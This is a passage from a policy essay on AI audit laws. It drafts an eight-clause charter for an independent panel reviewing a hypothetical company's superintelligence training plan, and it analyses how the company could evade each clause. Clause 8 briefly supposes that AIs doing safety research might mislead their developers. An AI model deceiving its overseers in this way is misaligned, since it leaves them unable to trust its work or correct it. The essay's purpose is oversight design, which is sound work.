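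A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, according to Sen. McNerney's office. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to use such organisations. They would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That question is closer to strategy than anything in Illinois, but the verifiers would consider one model at a time, and the developer would still hire them. The bill would also override state audit laws. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger ones stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

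Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said in December that his colleagues were still working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. At the same event Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is reasonable for compliance audits, but no standard exists for judging a plan to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A company with such a plan therefore needs a panel that can argue about it.

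### A charter for Larkfield

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to spend $40 billion on training an AI that can take over its research. That AI would design its successors, and Larkfield would rely on these systems to work out how to keep superintelligence under control. The chief executive says rivals will build such an AI first if Larkfield waits. The directors want a review before they commit the money.

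> Clause 1. The panel will advise whether Larkfield should carry out the plan, change it, delay it until stated conditions are met, or stop trying to build superintelligence. Nobody may narrow this question without the panel's published consent.

This clause guards against capture through the terms of reference, which happened at Enron, and requires the panel to test the claim about rivals. Case evidence supports the clause, but no experimental evidence does. The review will take longer because the panel has to study competitors and governments as well as Larkfield's safety work, and staff or investors may panic if they hear that the directors are considering stopping. Larkfield could evade the clause by splitting the project and showing the panel only one part, so the charter should define the plan by what the AI is meant to do, whatever Larkfield calls it.

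> Clause 2. A national academy of science that takes no money from Larkfield will appoint seven members. Larkfield may object to a nominee only for a conflict of interest, and only in public. Clause 3. Before Larkfield announced the plan, two of the members must have argued publicly that nobody should build superintelligence soon, and two others must have argued publicly that companies should. Groups on each side will nominate candidates for that side's two seats. The academy will draw the other three members by lot from a list of qualified people who have taken neither position.

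An appointing body often lets the parties strike a few names from a list, but even a few strikes can make a one-sided panel much more likely. Suppose the academy drew all seven members by lot from 20 people, five of whom opposed building superintelligence. The panel would have about an 8% chance of including no opponent. If Larkfield first struck three of the opponents, that chance would rise to 33%. Reserving seats for opponents removes this risk, and outsiders can check the rule by counting seats, which they can't do with a requirement that the panel be "fairly balanced".

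Clause 2 guards against capture and Clause 3 against advocacy. The charter's requirement that members already hold their views is based on experiments on authentic dissent, which are only suggestive. The split of two, two and three members is a matter of judgement. Judging by the eight-week collaboration of 2023, people this far apart will probably not converge, so each member should sign a separate vote with reasons. The drawbacks are that a committed opponent with access to the plans may leak them, and that the three undecided members may know the subject less well than the other four. A sponsor determined to get around the rules would cultivate a friendly critic and get a sympathetic group to nominate him, or let the academy hope for a large donation later.

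> Clause 4. Members may read any document, log or message about the plan, choose their own samples, and interview any employee in private. Larkfield will release current and former staff from agreements that would stop them from answering. The report will list whatever the panel asked for and did not get.

The evidence for this clause is fairly strong. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity, and only sampling revealed it. The clause's last sentence borrows from California. To limit the loss of secrecy, Larkfield can require members to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies, as Illinois allows. Even so, seven more people will know how it trains its models, and foreign spies will take an interest in those people. Executives who want to hide something can discuss it by telephone, or copy in a lawyer and claim legal privilege.

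> Clause 5. Larkfield will pay the whole budget to the academy before the members start work. For two years after the report, members may not accept a job, fee, grant or shares from Larkfield, its rivals or their main investors.

The clause includes rivals because they would gain if the panel stopped Larkfield. Paying in advance prevents Larkfield from swaying the panel by threatening to cut its budget, and a panel that meets once has no contract to renew. Medical research gives some reason to think that a sponsor's money biases conclusions, but there is no comparable evidence for a ban on later employment, and two years is a guess. The clause will also keep many of the best-qualified people off the panel, because they will refuse to give up two years of job offers. Larkfield could still hint at a job in the third year, or have its wealthy employees make the grants.

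> Clause 6. The panel will publish its report on a date fixed in advance. Larkfield may request cuts to protect security or trade secrets, and a retired judge with a technical adviser will rule on them within 14 days. The panel will describe each cut and state whether it affects a conclusion.

Under the Illinois law the company decides what to redact. A judge is less likely to treat embarrassing material as a trade secret, but more likely to publish something dangerous without recognising the danger. Choosing a judge means deciding which error is worse, and no case in this history has tested that choice. There is slightly more evidence for requiring a description of each cut, because METR and Redwood were able to give readers a similar assurance about their cuts. Larkfield could defeat the timetable by sending the judge 2,000 requests on the first day, so the charter should cap the number.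 Larkfield could also leak the favourable half of the report early, and most people would have stopped reading by the time the full text appeared.

> Clause 7. Within 30 days the directors will answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any they reject. Until then Larkfield will not start the training run or sign contracts that it cannot cancel.

The written answer is meant to stop the company from ignoring the review, and the standstill is meant to prevent a review held for show after the decision has been made. The president has a year to report on a response to public recommendations from a presidential advisory committee, but Larkfield's plan could be out of date by then. If the review takes four months, the directors will be holding the project for five, which will be harder if a rival announces a new model. The case for a standstill rests on reviews that came after the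 sponsor had already committed itself, but Larkfield could get around the rule by signing its largest contracts the week before it adopts the charter. There is less evidence for requiring a written answer. The Israeli navy never answered the letter about Hezbollah's missiles, but nobody has shown that an obligation to answer produces better decisions, and a company lawyer can write a long, polite reply that addresses none of the review's points.

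> Clause 8. The training run will not start if four members find either that Larkfield cannot reliably tell whether the AIs doing its safety research are misleading it, or that its case for building depends on an unsupported claim about rivals. Larkfield may return with new evidence.

The directors name these findings in advance, which makes it much harder to stage a review that can't change anything. Each finding would undermine a step the plan depends on. If the AIs that check later AIs may be lying, nobody knows whether the safety research works, and if rivals are not close behind, the main reason to hurry disappears.

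The number of votes matters too. Assume that the two opponents always vote to stop and the two supporters never do, so the three undecided members settle it. Suppose each of them, voting independently, would stop an unsound plan 70% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time. If four votes are enough, two of the three must agree, and the panel stops an unsound plan with probability

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 78%

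and a sound one with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

If the charter required five votes, all three would have to agree, and the figures would fall to 34% and 1%. The four-vote rule catches many more bad plans but blocks some good ones. Even if only one such plan in ten is unsound, four votes is the better rule as long as carrying out an unsound plan is at least about twice as bad as stopping a sound one. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will consider it well over twice as bad. The percentages are invented, and members who talk to each other for four months won't vote independently, so this clause rests on judgement more than any other clause does.

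The rule that lets outsiders stop the run is also the easiest to defeat. Under the US advisory committee law, the function of committees should be ["advisory only"], and Larkfield's directors may likewise argue that their duties to shareholders forbid them to hand such a decision to outsiders. They also wrote the charter and can amend it. They could make it expensive to override a vote to stop by placing $2 billion with the academy and forfeiting it if the run starts anyway, but a company that believes it is about to win a $40 billion race might accept that loss. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would not help much, because the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a training run that has not begun will seldom look like one.
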